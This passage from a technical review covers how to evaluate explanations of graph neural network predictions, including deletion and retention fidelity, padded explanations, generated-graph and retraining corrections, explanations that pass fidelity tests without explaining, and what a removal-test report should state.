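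Both guarantees are exact, even in small samples, only if the tester knows the true predictions in steps 1 and 2. In practice, the tester has to estimate these predictions. The paper proves that if the estimates come from suitably regularised models, the two distributions of losses converge as the data grow, but it only conjectures that the estimates preserve the sign of each difference. The p-value also does not measure how much the input matters, so the tester still needs a removal score.

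These tests apply to scores averaged over many cases. The score of one edge in one graph has no sampling error, because deleting the edge again from the same fixed model gives the same number.

### Deletion and retention fidelity

Once the scores have been turned into an explanatory subgraph, the tester can check whether the prediction needs that subgraph and whether the subgraph is enough. Write p(G) for the probability that the GNN gives its original answer on the full graph, and S for the explanatory subgraph. Then

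deletion fidelity = p(G) − p(G without S)

retention fidelity = p(G) − p(S alone).

A high deletion fidelity shows that the explanation is necessary, and a low retention fidelity shows that it is sufficient. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls these scores Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. It also gives versions based on accuracy, which are less sensitive because a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6 does not change the predicted class.

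In the triangle example, the evidence at node j can reach node i directly or through k. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 0.90 and a loss of 0.7 to a probability of 0.50, so losing both routes lowers the probability by 0.41, calculated from the unrounded values.

| Explanation | Deletion fidelity | Retention fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| i–j | 0 | 0 |
| i–k and j–k | 0 | 0 |
| i–j and i–k | 0.41 | 0 |
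| j–k | 0 | 0.41 |

Either route alone scores perfectly on retention but fails completely on deletion. Only the third explanation does well on both measures, because removing i–j and i–k cuts both routes.

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two measures into a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of deletion fidelity and one minus retention fidelity. The score is zero for i–j alone and 0.58 for the third explanation. It doesn't show why i–j failed, so the tester should report both measures. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) also argues for measuring both, particularly because most real data sets have no known correct explanation to compare with.

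Gem scores edges by necessity, but its main evaluation tests sufficiency by checking whether the kept subgraph preserves the prediction. A low result therefore does not show that the edge scores were wrong, and a high one does not show that the prediction needs the selected edges. This mismatch could help explain why accuracy figures for Gem vary between papers, but nobody has tested this.

The choice of label can also cause a mismatch. *GANExplainer* (2023) calls one of Gem's explanations incorrect because the GNN classified the kept edges differently from the whole molecule. But the GNN had misclassified the whole molecule, and there are only two classes, so its answer for the kept edges was right. Gem's distillation looks for edges that support the true label, so we can expect it to fail a test based on the GNN's own answer when that answer is wrong.

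### Explanations padded with irrelevant edges

Deletion fidelity doesn't account for the size of an explanation. Suppose a GNN with one round of message passing predicts the label of the first node in a chain of 11. Only the first of the ten edges can affect the prediction. Deleting that edge has the same effect as deleting all ten, so an explanation containing all ten edges scores as well as the correct one, which contains only the first.

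Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that several common measures of necessity share this problem. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation at random. Deleting one edge always removes the relevant edge from the correct explanation, but does so only a tenth of the time in the padded one. They set the number from the average graph size in the data set, so it does not depend on the particular graph or explanation.

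They compared this with a measure that deletes a random share of the explanation's edges. When the explanations grew from 30 to 90 per cent of the edges in an artificial data set, the older measure rose from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

Measures of sufficiency can also disagree. Azzolin and colleagues scored three GNNs that produce their own explanations, all on the same data set. When the test both deleted edges outside the explanation and swapped in material from other graphs, the scores were 81, 78 and 65. When it only deleted a fixed number of edges, they were 82, 84 and 73, which reversed the order of the first two models. The tester therefore has to say which changes the measure allows.

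A perfect score isn't always desirable either. Some GNNs are injective, which means that any input difference within reach of the message passing changes the output at least slightly. A strictly sufficient explanation of a node prediction from such a model has to include the whole computation graph, so it is uninformative. Explanations of these models are useful only if the tester tolerates small changes in the output.

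### When the test graphs are unlike any real graph

Retention fidelity tests the GNN on a fragment of a graph, but the GNN may not have been trained on fragments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, measured the effect on 3,000 artificial graphs, each made by attaching a house, a cycle or a crane shape to a random tree. The GNN gave the correct class an average probability of 0.958 on full graphs but 0.438 on the attached shape alone. In one case it gave "house" a probability of 0.21 for the complete house and 0.70 for a less informative fragment, so retention fidelity would have ranked the wrong explanation higher.

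The proposed remedy, the Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluator, builds plausible full graphs around the explanation and runs the GNN on those. The justification is a causal diagram in which the shift from full graphs to fragments affects both the subgraph and the prediction, which makes it a confounder. Nobody can measure this shift directly, so the backdoor adjustment that OrphicX uses isn't possible here.

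They use the front-door adjustment instead. It works when the whole effect passes through an intermediate variable that the confounder does not influence. Here the intermediate variable is a generated graph G* that contains the explanation S:

P(y | do(S)) = sum over G* of P(G* | S) × [sum over S′ of P(y | G*, S′) × P(S′)].

The first factor is how likely the generator is to complete S as G*. The part in square brackets is the effect of G* on the prediction, averaged over the subgraphs S′ that could have led to it. If the GNN's output depends only on the graph it receives, this inner average changes nothing, and the formula reduces to the GNN's average output over the generated graphs. This is similar to filling in the missing columns of a table conditional on the known ones.

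The generator is a graph auto-encoder that adds edges to the explanation. Wu and colleagues trained it together with a second network whose task is to distinguish generated graphs from real ones. In one example, a GNN classified a film review as negative, and the explanation included the word "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". The GNN gave "negative" a probability of 0.385 when given the explanation alone and an average of 0.913 across 50 generated graphs.

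They then ranked six explanation methods with and without the correction and compared both rankings with a reference ranking, using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. For the artificial graphs and handwritten digits, the reference ranked the methods by how well they found the known shape or digit. For the reviews, it was based on the judgement of 70 volunteers.

| Graphs | Explanation alone | With generated graphs |
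|---|---|---|
| Attached shapes | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Film reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

The improvement on the digits is less convincing than it looks because the ranking rests on very small differences. The corrected scores of the six methods ranged only from 10.8 to 12.3 per cent, and guessing among ten digits would give about 10 per cent. The generator also removes only part of the distortion. For the attached shapes, it raised the average probability from 0.438 to 0.603, about a third of the way to the 0.958 for full graphs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can add edges only between nodes already in the explanation and that some of the generated sentences are ungrammatical.

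Using generated graphs can also give the wrong part a high score. If houses in the training data usually appear with a certain kind of tree, the generator may complete a piece of that tree with a house. The piece would then score well because of the house, even if the GNN doesn't use the piece.

### Retraining on reduced graphs

GInX-Eval, from Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, makes the reduced graphs familiar to the model by training it on them:

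1. Explain every graph in the training and test sets.
2. Delete the highest-ranked 10 per cent of edges from every graph.
3. Continue training the GNN on the reduced training graphs, and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
4. Repeat with 20 per cent of the edges, and so on up to 90 per cent.

The GInX score is one minus the test accuracy, so a higher score means the deleted edges were more informative. A second score, EdgeRank, is higher for methods that put the most informative edges first. It multiplies each rise in the GInX score by the share of edges still present before that deletion, then adds up the results. A rise of 0.10 adds 0.10 to EdgeRank if it follows the deletion of the first tenth of the edges, and 0.02 if it follows the deletion of the ninth tenth.

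Amara and colleagues checked the procedure with a deliberately bad ranking, which deletes the edges known to be irrelevant first. On artificial graphs containing houses or grids, accuracy fell under this ranking if they did not retrain the GNN, even though the relevant edges were still there. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply after they deleted 10 per cent of the edges using the correct ranking, and after 20 per cent using a random one.

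On the MUTAG molecules, Amara and colleagues first deleted the edges that experts had labelled as important, then continued until 90 per cent of all edges were gone. Accuracy fell by 0.18 with retraining and by 0.25 without it. The paper later gives 28 per cent for what appears to be the same retrained test. The labelled edges make up about 4 per cent of all edges, so most of the deleted edges were unlabelled. Amara and colleagues recommend comparing methods on this data set after deleting 10 per cent of the edges.

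As with tables, retraining measures how well a GNN could do without the deleted edges, rather than how much the existing GNN depends on them. Suppose a GNN relies on nitro groups that nearly always occur with an equally predictive ring. An explanation that highlights the nitro groups is right about this GNN. But after the tester deletes them and retrains, the GNN can learn to use the rings, so accuracy hardly falls and the explanation scores badly. The difference between 0.18 and 0.25 therefore combines the effect of training on sparse graphs with the effect of learning to use other evidence.

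Amara and colleagues also report that several popular methods, including Grad-CAM and PGExplainer, did no better than a random ranking. This is weaker evidence against those methods than it seems, because on most of the data sets the random ranking reduced accuracy about as much as the correct one, so the test could barely distinguish good methods from poor ones there.

The retrained model may also learn from which parts were deleted. If an explanation method always deletes a ring from molecules in one class and a nitro group from molecules in the other, the model can predict the class from which part is missing.

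### Deleting only some of the edges

Deleting less is another way to keep the test graphs realistic, and it takes less computation. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that ordinary fidelity often departs from a formal definition of a good explanation because deletion shifts the distribution of the graphs. Its alternative, Robust Fidelity, deletes random subsets of edges and averages the results. It deletes some of the explanation's edges to measure necessity and some of the other edges to measure sufficiency. Di Mauro and colleagues group it with F-Fidelity (2025) as measures that randomise or fine-tune the evaluation.

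Partial deletion makes redundant evidence harder to detect. Suppose the test deletes each edge in the explanation with probability 0.3. An edge that carries all the evidence is missing 30 per cent of the time. If two edges carry the same evidence, both are missing only 9 per cent of the time, so the explanation's score is less than a third as high.

### Explanations that pass without explaining

Some GNNs produce their own explanations. One part of the model selects a subgraph, and another makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how the subgraph can fail to be a sufficient explanation, even though this design seems to guarantee one.

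In one example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which provide no information about the answer. The first part of the model counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The second part uses the selected node's colour to give the answer. The model is always right, even though its explanation is always irrelevant to the task.

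Such an explanation can pass both fidelity tests. Suppose a graph has more red nodes than blue, so the model selects the green node. If the tester keeps only the green node, there are no red or blue nodes to count, and the model selects green again and gives the same output. If the tester deletes the green node, the second part of the model has no input and its output changes to 0.5. The green node is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the output, but only because the model uses it to pass on a decision based on the red and blue nodes.

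Azzolin and colleagues trained three kinds of GNN to give irrelevant explanations like this and recorded how often each measure rejected them. The table gives the range across the three.

| Graphs | Retention fidelity | Deletion fidelity | Robust Fidelity (sufficiency) | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 100% |
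| Molecules | 21–70% | 4–5% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| Film reviews | 8–51% | 9–44% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

EST, their own measure of sufficiency, allows more kinds of change to the rest of the graph than the other measures do. It was the most reliable overall, but it still accepted about half of the bad explanations on the coloured nodes and the reviews. No measure in the comparison is enough on its own to confirm an explanation. In the coloured-node example, changing the numbers of red and blue nodes while keeping the green one would show what the model uses. A tester who suspects a particular input can run that kind of experiment directly.

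### Comparing with planted or labelled structure

The share of an explanation's edges that match a planted shape or expert labels is meaningful only when compared with the share expected by chance. The labelled edges make up about 4 per cent of the edges in MUTAG but 22 per cent in BA-2Motifs, an artificial data set. An explanation in which 20 per cent of the edges are correct is therefore at about five times the chance rate on MUTAG and slightly below it on BA-2Motifs.

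Agreement with human labels shows that the explanation method found what a person expected, but the model may rely on something else, as did the GNNs that used patches of an image instead of the digit. In 2026 Azzolin and colleagues also produced models whose explanations closely matched the human labels but left out other attributes the models used. They conclude that a match with human expectations does not show that an explanation is trustworthy. The same caution applies to the Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluator, because two of its three reference rankings came from matches with known structure.

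A mismatch can be informative if the tester follows it up. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates graphs that a GNN associates strongly with a class. For some classes, these graphs did not match the planted shape, which suggested that the GNN was relying on partly correct features. The researchers then built graphs with those features but without the full shape. The GNN assigned a large share of them to the class, which showed that the explanation had revealed a fault in the model.

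GInX-Eval can test labels that are in doubt. If deleting the labelled edges and retraining reduces accuracy, but deleting the same number of other edges does not, the labelled edges carry information that the rest of the graph can't replace. If accuracy stays the same, the labels may be wrong or other edges may carry the same information.

### What to report

For graphs, a report should include the four details that Di Mauro and colleagues recommend: the removal procedure, output, target class and unit of removal. A report of a removal test on any kind of data should also state:

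- whether the model stayed fixed or was retrained, and what replaced the removed input;
- whether the score compares the output with the true answer or with the model's original output;
- what was removed at a time, and the scores of any correlated or duplicate inputs when removed together;
- an interval for every averaged score, and whether it describes the trained models or the data;
- the deletion and retention fidelity of the explanation, its size, and the results for random explanations of the same size;
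- how far the altered inputs differ from the training data, and whether generated inputs or retraining changed the result;
- for any comparison with known structure, the match expected by chance and the evidence that the model uses that structure.
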